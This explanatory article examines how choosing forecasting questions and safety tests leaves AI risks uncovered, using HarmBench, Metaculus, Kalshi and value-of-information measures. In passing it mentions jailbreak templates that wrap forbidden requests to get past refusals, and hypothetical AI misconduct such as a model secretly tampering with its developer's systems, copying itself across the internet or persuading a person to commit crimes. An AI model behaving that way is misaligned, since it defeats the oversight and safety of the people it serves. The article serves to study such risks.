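# Coverage gaps from question selection in AI risk forecasting and safety evaluations

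## What is a coverage gap in forecasting and safety testing?

A coverage gap is risk from failures that nobody has written a question or a test about. Coverage gaps matter for AI because much of what people know in advance about its dangers comes from forecasting and testing. Forecasters put probabilities on questions about future events, such as whether a model will reach a certain level of skill by a certain date. Testers give a model a set of tasks, usually before its release, and count how often it behaves badly. In both cases, someone chooses the questions or tasks, and the results cover only those. Both methods can therefore miss a large danger, even when the forecaster has an excellent record and the model passes every test.

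### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question concerns a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. For example, 293 people on the public forecasting website Metaculus answered the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best result for 2025 was 40.7%, and the question resolved No, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field.

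Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, deal with edge cases and plan for the source disappearing. It also recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened.

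People answer with a probability, and the site scores it once the outcome is known. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the basic measure is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Full certainty in the right answer scores 0, the maximum, and putting 99% on the wrong answer scores −4.6. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. For example, on a rescaled version where a 50% forecast scores 0, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and answers 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an average of +28. Exaggerating to 90% cuts that average to +21. Over many questions, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events they rated at 80% happen, and likewise at other levels.

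None of these methods apply to a question that nobody wrote. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes this point about forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival, where tracking short-run events helps only "if the events on our radar screen are actual precursors" of the catastrophe.

### How an evaluation suite works

An evaluation suite is a set of tests used to judge a model's risks. Its designers start from a threat model, which states the harms, routes to harm and settings they want to cover, and must then turn each concern into something measurable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, lists the steps in order: decide why you are testing, define the exact ability or behaviour to measure,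 choose test items, decide how to present them to the model, and decide how to score the output.

HarmBench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed, reusable test set with a scoring rule), illustrates how a safety test produces a score. In one setting, testers take "jailbreak" templates, texts that real users have wrapped around forbidden requests to get past a model's refusals, and insert their own request, such as one that would violate copyright. The model fails if it does what it should have refused. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of the copyright items, for a pass rate of about 99.4%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as a worked case.

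That number applies only to requests of this type in templates of this type. More items would narrow the margin of error for similar requests, but would not show whether a model deletes files while doing office work, for example. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, explains that a test can confirm that a dangerous behaviour is present but can never prove it absent, and that testers can only look for what they anticipate. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record which aspects of a concern they have excluded.

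### Coverage by count and by risk

Failure modes (distinct ways in which an AI system, or its use, can cause harm) differ enormously in how much harm they are likely to do. The obvious measure of coverage, the share of nameable failure modes that a suite tests, ignores these differences. If people can name ten failure modes and the suite has tests for eight, coverage by this measure is 80%, however much harm the other two are likely to do.

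Risk analysts have a better starting point. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each line of their table holds a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. Following them, give failure mode i a probability pᵢ, as it stands before any test results come in, and a severity sᵢ. The product pᵢ × sᵢ is the expected harm from that mode, and coverage is a ratio:

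coverage = (sum of pᵢ × sᵢ over the modes that some question or test addresses) ÷ (sum of pᵢ × sᵢ over all modes)

Whatever share is left over is the coverage gap. The modes must not overlap, or the same harm enters the sum twice.

Here is an invented example with ten modes, in arbitrary units of harm.

| | Number of modes | Probability of each | Severity of each | Expected harm, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
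| In the suite | 8 | 10% | 50 | 40 |
| Left out | 2 | 3% | 1,000 | 60 |

Coverage is 80% by count and 40% by risk. Suppose forecasters also write questions about the eight listed modes and are perfectly calibrated, so events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Coverage by risk is still 40%, because their accuracy on those modes gives no information about the other two. It also stays at 40% if the model passes every test in the suite. Even if a pass meant the harm could no longer happen, the passes would remove 40 units of risk and leave the 60 units from the two untested modes.

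A count also depends on how finely someone divides the list. If each of the eight tested modes were split in two, the suite would address 16 of 18 modes, or 89%, though no one would have learned anything new. The risk-weighted figure would stay at 40%.

Real data show the same unevenness. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of a benchmark's prompts for sexual content (80.6%) and for violence and extremism (84.8%). Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often each type of request appears in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Estimated exposure was roughly 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, a tenfold difference. These estimates don't account for severity, which could easily reverse the order.

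Kaplan and Garrick warned against multiplying probability by consequence, and preferred to say that risk is probability "and" consequence. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, yet few people would treat them alike. The ratio is useful for showing how far a list can fall short, but it leaves out too much to fully describe a danger, particularly when the worry is about rare catastrophes.

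A bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate the denominator, partly because even the listed modes have only rough values. This is true even of copyright infringement, a well-defined harm with court records to draw on. To estimate the yearly cost of GPT-4 Turbo's copyright failures, Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rate by the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts, the share of alleged infringements that end in court, the yearly traffic of a medium-sized platform and a typical damages award. They got about $10,000, which they offer only as an order-of-magnitude illustration. They had no figure for how many jailbreaks concern copyright, so they used the figure for all jailbreaks. With larger awards, the estimate rises about a hundredfold.

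The other problem is that "all modes" includes modes nobody has thought of. If the example had an eleventh mode, unknown to everyone, with an expected harm of 100, coverage by risk would drop from 40% to 20% without changing any test result or forecast.

Nuclear engineers argued about this problem half a century ago. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of reactor accidents, complained that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so they worried about the scenarios "you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method and added a category called "other" to the list, proposing to estimate its probability as they would for any other category. But they denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. Their reply assumes that the analyses leave out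 about as much as each other, which seems doubtful when one option is a new technology and the other has decades of experience behind it.

In the keynote address *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis, even in nuclear power, where the methods are most mature. Garrick thought much of this incompleteness was avoidable. Analysts knew how to do more complete assessments but didn't, often because regulations did not require them.

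The word "coverage" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. On Metaculus, it means the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a prediction standing. Surveys of tests often use it to describe how much testing each category gets. For example, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates benchmark coverage of "tool misuse and unsafe actions" as high and of direct misuse as moderate. Such ratings show where the tests are, but not how much of the total harm lies in each category.

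### Four cases, three of them gaps

When an AI system causes harm that no forecast or test warned of, there are four possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

A coverage gap may exist because nobody imagined the failure. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who reached into his mailbox, where somebody had put a rattlesnake. If someone had asked him beforehand whether reaching in was risky, he would have said of course not. Answering more carefully could not have helped him, because the question would have seemed pointless.

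A coverage gap can also exist when people have imagined a risk but no one has written a question or test for it. The Metaculus guidelines give the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The answer would be great to know, but the question struggles to pass the Clairvoyance Test because it is unclear how anyone would tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus advises replacing such a question with several specific, testable ones. If nobody does, people may still discuss the concern, but it never becomes a forecasting question.

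Third, someone may ask about a concern but word the question in a way that misses it. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment, so the market resolved No. Gil notes that the damage was mild because traders had apparently forecast the launch itself, which was the information people wanted. The result was worse in an AI survey that Epoch AI reviewed, which invited 421 people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion, the danger of models manipulating people. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its framework, so the question resolved neither way, even though the danger remained.

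Tests can miss their target in the same way. One bias benchmark has the model read about a doctor with two patients, one slim and one obese, and say which of them has had healthy habits recently. Yu and colleagues object that real medical questions look nothing like this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation also steers testing towards whatever a machine can easily score. A test that misses its target shouldn't count towards coverage merely because its title names the right harm. If two of the eight tests in the example above miss their target, coverage by risk is 30%, though the published list still shows eight tests.

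The last case is different in kind because the question was clear and relevant, but forecasters underestimated progress. The same survey asked about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the best model reached 82%. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. That outcome alone is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten. But Epoch AI read the forecasters' written reasons and found that many had not expected models to give meaningful help to non-experts.

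Only the first three cases are coverage gaps. Better forecasters, more careful graders and larger samples help reduce wrong answers, but they don't add missing failures to the list.

It can be hard to tell whether a test has the wrong form or gives a wrong answer. CeSIA recalls that GPT-4 at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft, but played well once researchers connected it to suitable software. If real users will have such software, a test without it has the wrong form. If the testers meant to draw out the model's best performance and did it badly, the test was sound but its answer was wrong.

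### Known and unknown risks

A second way to sort risks is by what people know about them. Risk managers call this the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who popularised its terms. Yu and colleagues apply a version to AI that sorts risks by awareness (whether people are watching for a risk) and understanding (whether they have evidence of how it works). The examples below are theirs, and the last column matches each quadrant to the cases above.

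| Quadrant | Aware? | Understood? | AI example | Where it usually falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | Toxic text in response to documented prompts | Asked, though perhaps in the wrong form or with a wrong answer |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | New jailbreaks within a familiar category of attack | Imagined but not asked, or asked in a form that misses |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | Distribution shift: worse performance on inputs unlike the training data | Imagined but not asked |
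| Unknown unknowns | No | No | Herding among several AI agents that interact | Never imagined |

The matrix matches the four cases only loosely, because it classifies what people know, while the cases describe what people did with that knowledge. Unknown knowns are especially hard to place. Machine-learning researchers have studied distribution shift for years, so somebody had certainly imagined it, but a safety tester who has never read that work does not know about it. This kind of gap ought to be the easiest to close, since the knowledge already exists in a neighbouring field. Even so, most of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed belong in the top row of the matrix.

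Any example of an unknown unknown in the bottom row is something that somebody has since found. Herding is in the table because researchers put several models into a shared environment and watched what they did. A tester who now writes a test for herding is testing a known risk. The label "test for unknown unknowns" can therefore only describe how a benchmark's designers searched, because they could not have listed in advance what they would find.

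## How do forecasting questions get chosen, and what is left out?

A worry about AI can be familiar to every specialist and never be put to forecasters, because someone first has to turn it into a published question. Forecasting sites receive many more question ideas than they publish. They favour questions that staff can resolve with little effort from public sources and that enough people want to answer, and neither preference has much to do with how much harm an event would cause.

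### From idea to publication

Metaculus staff write many of the site's questions, and any logged-in user can propose others. Elected volunteer moderators usually approve a proposed question or ask for changes within a week or two. Metaculus says in its FAQ that it gets a large volume of submissions, many of them well written, and approves only as many as its forecasters can give proper attention.

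Under Metaculus's guidelines, moderators also reject questions that would interest only the question writer's friends, and questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough to justify the work. They generally avoid questions about harmful acts, since somebody with enough at stake might commit the act to win, though they can make exceptions where the public interest is clear. They also refuse questions that would spread dangerous information. In a separate checklist, Metaculus advises moderators against questions that depend on a person or organisation using particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vaguer ones. The Metaculus homepage gives the top places to new questions and to those with recent comments, votes and forecasts, which draws more attention to questions that are already active.

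Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting firm Good Judgment, collects question ideas in a comment thread. In the current thread, *What forecasting questions should we ask?* (2026), users post suggestions and upvote the ones they like, with no scoring. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, clients can also put their own questions to the site's users, either singly or as a set with its own branded page.

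Kalshi is a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. According to Kalshi's *Suggesting a New Market*, anyone proposing a market must give a title, a reason for creating the market, a source for settling the outcome and a closing date. Staff then check that traders couldn't easily manipulate the market, that it wouldn't encourage harmful behaviour and that the source is reliable. Kalshi's *Where do markets come from* reports that "the vast majority of submissions" fail at this stage. Staff write detailed terms for the rest and certify the contracts to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator. Polymarket, a rival exchange, takes suggestions through Discord and X. Polymarket Guide's *Suggesting Markets* lists similar requirements: a question, its possible outcomes,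 the rules and the sources.

Exchanges also have to make money. Kalshi's *Trading Fees*, filed with the regulator, sets the fee at 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The fee on 100 contracts is $1.75 at a price of 50 cents and 7 cents at a price of 1 cent, although the two sides together put up $100 in both cases. The exchange therefore earns 25 times as much per contract on an event with an even chance as on one with a 1% chance. Polymarket uses a similar formula but charges nothing on geopolitics and world events, so fees can't explain why it lists those.

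Trading volume probably matters more than the shape of the formula. About 87% of the nearly $40 billion traded on Kalshi in the twelve months ending in February 2026 went on sport, according to *Kalshi fees*, a guide from the trading company River Markets. Pew Research Center (2026) picked ten Polymarket events to cover a wide range of topics. Three were ball games, and two were about social media posts by Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The only one about AI was on which company would have the best model at the end of April.

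### A pipeline that writes questions

Human moderators apply some of their standards by feel. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had to write theirs down, because they built a system in which language models propose, edit and reject the questions. They wanted a large set for comparing AI forecasters. The system works in five steps:

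1. It takes a "seed", a piece of text that supplies a subject. The researchers used 2,500 seeds, of which 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies.
2. An AI agent with web access reads the seed, does some research and proposes up to seven rough questions. This produced 14,073 drafts.
3. Another agent rewrites each draft with definitions, dates and a source for the answer.
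4. More agents grade the result for quality, for ambiguity and for whether a machine could find the answer later. A question needs the top grade on all three.
5. The system removes duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine.

An expert then resolved a random 100 of these questions by hand and found three that should be annulled because no fair answer was possible. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% for Metaculus over its history. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the machine-generated questions may be no better than Metaculus's on this measure. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions and judged 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

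Bosse and colleagues designed their questions to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and the questions do so. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 0.134 and its older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.179. To serve that purpose, the researchers rank clear resolution, timely resolution and a non-extreme base rate as primary criteria. They rank relevance to decisions as secondary because it depends on who is deciding. The finished set covers twelve topics, the largest being regulation, American government and the economy, and none of them is AI. The researchers note that generating questions from news favours current affairs over science and technology, and they suggest aiming later versions at subjects such as biosecurity and AI development.

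### What the filters remove

Forecasting questions must be resolvable, which excludes concerns that nobody can define tightly. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for ideas for a 2026 contest, tells readers to ask whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, not whether Congress will do a good job. Similarly, the instructions in the Bosse pipeline recommend that instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The missile question is much easier to check, but the answer would still be No if a naval blockade starved the island.

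Questions with short deadlines leave out harms that develop slowly. The contest was for questions whose answers would be known by the end of the year, and the pipeline's questions all had to resolve within eleven weeks. Metaculus is an exception, since it accepts questions about events decades away and lists the far future among its main interests, but forecasters on those questions may wait decades for a score. A close deadline can also turn a question about an institution's plans into one that mostly measures how slowly institutions move. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions on whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No.

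Forecasting questions need public evidence to resolve, so they leave out events that happen out of sight. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence on obscure matters, such as how many Venezuelan names the US Treasury has added to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents that resolved the questions got that one wrong, apparently because they found no reports. Some AI failures would be just as hard to see from outside. If a model tampered with its developer's internal systems and the company said nothing, a question about such tampering would resolve No. A question about whether the company will admit to it would depend on the company's choice of words, which Metaculus warns against.

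Questions about technical failures that few people have heard of draw little audience interest. On Metaculus such a question might pass review and then sit low on the homepage, while on an exchange it would attract few trades. Law and caution exclude other questions, including some about the worst outcomes. Kalshi's *Prohibited Markets* lists war, terrorism, assassination and unlawful activity as subjects that federal rules bar from regulated exchanges. A market on whether terrorists will use AI to build a weapon would fall under that ban. There are good reasons for the ban, since an attacker could profit from a market on the attack, but it also means there is no market price that might have warned people.

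### Why rare catastrophes drop out

The filter that matters most for extreme risks is the requirement that outcomes be uncertain, which is explicit in the Bosse pipeline. The agent that drafts questions must choose ones where a good forecast would fall between 5% and 95%. The agent that rewrites them should aim for 30% to 70% if it can, moving any numerical threshold to the point where the outcome is least certain. It is also instructed to avoid questions where forecasters can do little better than look up how often something happens, such as whether there will be a magnitude 7 earthquake before the end of the year. The researchers had also planned to drop any question that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, but they didn't because so few questions were affected, which is unsurprising given those instructions.

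A short horizon and a requirement that outcomes be uncertain exclude much more together than either would alone. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, spread evenly over time. Few people would call that a small risk, but its chance of happening in any eleven-week window is about 0.2%, far below the 5% floor. To reach 5% in eleven weeks, it would need an annual chance of more than 20%.

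The filter also applies regardless of severity. In the previous section's invented example of ten failure modes, the eight with a 10% probability would pass the 5% floor, but the two with a 3% probability would be excluded, even though they account for 60% of the expected harm.

Someone building a test for forecasters has sound reasons to leave out very unlikely events. If a rare event doesn't happen, the log score gives a forecast of 0.1% only 0.009 more than a forecast of 1%, though the second forecaster thinks the danger is ten times as great. It would take several hundred similar questions to tell the two forecasters apart by their results. If the event is human extinction, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts after it happened. The practice seems to be older than the pipeline. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why is EA so enthusiastic about forecasting*,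 the research that made forecasting tournaments famous also used only events that the question writers considered 5% to 95% likely.

Metaculus has no such floor, and its FAQ mentions events that forecasters can put at 99.9%. But forecasters build a good record there, or in any tournament, mostly on events that are neither rare nor unprecedented. Karger and colleagues want people who forecast existential risk to practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, because even experienced professionals are unprepared for probabilities that low.

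### How a question loses the concern behind it

In 2023, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of questions, *AI safety forecasting questions*, to help it understand where AI was going. The list is useful here because its writers first decided what they wanted to know, then asked whether a tournament could address it. They rated each question's importance from one to three stars. They labelled many of the three-star questions, some as a good fit for forecasting tournaments and others as written like forecasting questions but unresolvable or too hard to resolve.

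The section on the speed of AI progress has 25 three-star questions. Eight have the tournament label and nine have the unresolvable label. The other eight are marked for research, rough estimation or data gathering, or have no label.

The eight tournament questions cover topics such as the computing power used in the largest training run, the share of national income paid as salaries, and how many cities have driverless taxis, but none is about whether an AI will act against people. The nine questions that the writers thought unfit include how much risk of an AI takeover comes from models trained with far more computing power than GPT-4, how likely such a model is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, and whether an AI will persuade a person to commit a crime for the AI's purposes. Four of the nine concern spending or computing power, so danger isn't the only thing that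 makes a question hard to resolve.

The writers call the boundary between the two labels "fairly arbitrary", and they expected the play-money market Manifold to accept more questions than Metaculus would. They also proposed a "resolution council", a panel to settle hard questions by judgement. For the question about crime, the panel would state a probability that the event had happened, and the platform would have to score forecasts against that probability instead of a Yes or No.

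A question with a clear answer may no longer reflect the worry that prompted it. In the table below, the first two columns come from the list or follow its stated reasons, and the third gives one way the question could fail to reflect the worry.

| Concern | Proposed question | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that can carry out long plans | When will the media credibly report that a model worked continuously on a task, and finished it, after writing as much as a person writes in a week (about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments)? | A fast model can write that much in a few hours without planning far ahead |
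| AI propaganda spoiling public information | Will major newspapers retract at least 25% more? | Retractions may rise because editors have become more careful |
| People trusting AI with important life decisions | When will a credible article describe a trend of people letting AI decide whether they leave a partner? | One editor's choice of story can settle it |
| Growth in general reasoning ability | When will a model get a perfect score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam? | The exam's answers may be in the model's training data |

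The list's notes mention the last of these problems and include some fixes. For a question about RobustBench, a leaderboard for models that resist deliberately misleading inputs, the answer is the date when somebody builds a model that could reach the target score, even if nobody submits it. Otherwise the answer would depend partly on whether researchers still cared about the leaderboard.

Questions about a future model's behaviour pose another difficulty because the answer depends on the world in which the model is built. The question about unauthorised copies therefore has two versions. In one, forecasters assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation, which is easier to think about, but each forecaster will imagine a different typical world. In the other, they give a probability across all possible worlds, which is better defined but harder to estimate.

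In the Bosse pipeline, some drift from the original question is deliberate. The agent that rewrites drafts is instructed to treat faithfulness to the original as desirable but secondary to the criteria for a good forecasting question. A human writer who wants a question to pass review faces similar pressure.

### Rigour, relevance and clusters of questions

Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. It is clearly relevant to ask whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe this century, but nobody can score the answers for decades. A question about whether a model will pass some score by December is easy to settle, but people can disagree about how much it tells us about the risk of catastrophe. They propose asking several questions together instead of looking for a single one that is both rigorous and relevant.

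They call the simplest version a cluster, which is a set of short-run indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and only weakly with one another. In their example, experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which rapid AI progress causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040.

An example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose an outcome has a 10% chance, and each of three signs is three times as likely to appear when the outcome is coming as when it isn't. Seeing one sign raises the chance to 25%. If the signs are independent apart from their link to the outcome, seeing all three raises it to 75%. If they always appear together, as three benchmarks of the same skill might, the second and third add no evidence and the chance stays at 25%.

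The two conditions are hard to satisfy together, however, because indicators that closely follow the same outcome also tend to follow one another. If three indicators are uncorrelated with one another, their correlations with the outcome can't all be higher than about 0.58. In a real cluster, therefore, some indicators will overlap or some will correlate only weakly with the outcome.

Metaculus has offered something similar to people working on AI safety. In an older thread, *What are some suggestions for questions to launch*, its AI team invited vague suggestions and offered to cover anything too hard for a single question with a "Bayesian question cluster". Clusters help with concerns that people can describe but not define. They help less with failures nobody has imagined, because someone must name an outcome before anyone can look for its early signs. The simplest clusters also rely on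 what Karger and colleagues call "informed observers' hunches", and finding out whether an indicator is worth asking about is a separate problem.

Their second tool, reciprocal scoring, is meant for questions that no event will settle soon. Researchers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Researchers can score the teams within days, even on a question about 2050. Teams can also predict each other's views on which questions are most worth asking, which adds some discipline to the choice of questions. The weakness is that two teams with the same blind spot will predict each other very well. Karger and colleagues accept that the method measures agreement, not truth, and would trust it only where it performs well against objective results.

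### The 2026 dispute over usefulness

Better clusters of questions could still miss what decision makers need to know. In a 2026 essay, *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former adviser at the British Treasury, complains that forecasters spend weeks on definitions and far less time finding out what organisations need to know. In the director's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who had built AI forecasting tools similarly reported that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability. The director adds that civil servants may send back a bare percentage as too technical before it reaches a minister.

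A former number one forecaster on Manifold went further that year, arguing in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasting hasn't proved very useful and that effective altruists should stop funding it.

The Swift Centre essay is one practitioner's account, and its author, who does training work, openly resents funders for preferring research and platforms. But the account is consistent with the Bosse pipeline and the 2023 list. The pipeline put relevance to decisions second. The list put importance first, but many of its most important questions turned out not to suit a tournament.

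The usual reply is that precise questions discipline a debate even when nobody acts on the exact number, and the essay's author agrees with much of it. People in policy meetings use words such as "perhaps" and "likely" to avoid committing to a view, and numbers prevent this. On this view, forecasts are most useful when two people in the same room discover that theirs are 40 points apart. Metaculus makes a related case for strict wording, comparing resolution criteria to a legal contract that gives everyone the same understanding of what they are predicting. Without that shared understanding, two people whose forecasts are 40 points apart may just have read the question differently.

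Both sides can be right, because they are describing different stages of the work. Precise wording helps once people have settled on a subject, but the officials in the essay were still stuck on choosing one. Two of them could agree on a careful forecast of a rival country's next AI model and never discuss the failure that later hurts them.

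## Can a question's value be measured before it is answered?

Forecasting researchers have a way to estimate how much a question's answer would teach, which could make it easier to choose what to study. They start from an ultimate question, which concerns a distant outcome they care about, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. A crux is a question that will be answered sooner and whose answer would change the forecast of the ultimate question. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the ultimate question, on average.

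### Putting a number on a crux

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For an event with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. As p approaches 0 or 100%, entropy falls to 0, because there is little left to find out. At 10% it is about 0.469 bits. The value of a crux is

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

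where p is the current forecast of the ultimate question, q is the probability that the crux resolves Yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts of the ultimate question after a Yes and after a No. The first term is the uncertainty now. The other two are the uncertainty that will remain, averaged over the two possible answers. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use this formula to test how well AI models come up with cruxes.

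The current forecast must equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, so p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀. A forecaster who expects the answer to raise their forecast on average should already have raised it.

VOI is also the average amount that knowing a question's answer would add to a forecaster's base-2 log score on the ultimate question.

Suppose the ultimate question stands at 10%, and compare two invented cruxes:

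| | Ordinary crux | Rare warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Yes (q) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Forecast after a Yes (p₁) | 30% | 90% |
| Forecast after a No (p₀) | 5% | 9.92% |
| VOI | 0.064 bits | 0.0025 bits |
| VOI as a percentage of the maximum | 13.6% | 0.5% |

For the ordinary crux, the sum is 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.064 bits. The rare sign is worth about 1/25 as much, even though seeing it would change the forecast far more.

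The last row gives VOI as a percentage of H(p). Learning the answer to the ultimate question would remove all of H(p), and no crux can be worth more than that, so the percentage runs from 0 to 100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare people whose initial forecasts are very different. A forecaster who puts the ultimate question at 0.25% can gain at most 0.025 bits, while one who puts it at 17% can gain up to about 0.66 bits.

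### Why most rare warning signs score badly

The rare sign in the table scores badly because the answer will almost certainly be No, and a No provides very little information. The sign would need about a 2.4% chance of appearing to score as well as the ordinary crux.

Rarity only partly explains this, because the score depends on how much of the total risk lies in futures where the sign appears. The sign has a 0.1% chance of appearing and a 90% chance of being followed by catastrophe if it does, so the chance of both is 0.09%. The total risk is 10%, so more than 99% of it lies in futures where the sign never appears. An equally rare sign can score well if it precedes most of the catastrophes a forecaster has in mind.

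VOI therefore scores individual warning signs lowest when a disaster could happen in many different ways. Suppose there are 25 signs like the one in the table, no two of which can appear together. A question about just one of them is worth 0.0025 bits and ranks near the bottom of any list. But a question about whether any of the 25 will appear has a 2.5% chance of a Yes and is worth about 0.067 bits, slightly more than the ordinary crux. Question writers can keep rare signs from ranking so low by joining them with "or", provided somebody has thought of each one.

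The formula also leaves out what people would do with the answer. A forecaster with ten hours for research should probably spend them on the ordinary crux. But for someone deciding which alarms to install, low VOI is a poor reason to leave out an alarm that is easy to set up and would call for immediate action if it went off.

### The Evidence Ratio

Karger and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2022. They wanted teams to arrange questions in a conditional tree, where each answer leads to new forecasts of the next question, ending at the ultimate question. To judge whether an event A belongs in the tree, they ask a panel of forecasters for the probability of a later event X if A happens, and again if it doesn't (written A′):

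Evidence Ratio = |mean of p(X|A) − mean of p(X|A′)| ÷ (ε + [SD of p(X|A) + SD of p(X|A′)] ÷ 2)

The means are averages over the panel, SD is the standard deviation of the panel's forecasts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high if A makes a big difference to the forecasts of X and the forecasters would agree once they knew about A.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented trees. One begins with whether AI will score above 70% on a test of software engineering by 2030. The chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The other begins with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of fast growth is 15% whether or not they win, so the numerator is zero.

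The Evidence Ratio ranks the two cruxes in the table in the opposite order from VOI. Suppose the panel's forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in every branch. The ordinary crux moves the forecast between 30% and 5%, for a ratio of 2.5. The rare sign moves it between 90% and 9.92%, for a ratio of 8. The formula doesn't include q, the probability that the event will happen.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of extinction but has a probability below 0.001%, with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, which are much more likely but would barely change the risk. They advise teams to look for questions between these extremes. VOI accounts for both an event's probability and its effect on the risk, which is a good reason to prefer it for ranking questions.

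The Evidence Ratio has one advantage over VOI: it accounts for disagreement. VOI describes one person's beliefs, and researchers usually average it over several people, so a single forecaster with an unusual view can push a question to the top of the list. The Evidence Ratio would score that question lower because the forecasters disagree.

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, used VOI to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting platforms do. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts in AI or existential risk, and three were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

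Each interviewee first gave a probability for the ultimate question. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would change that probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

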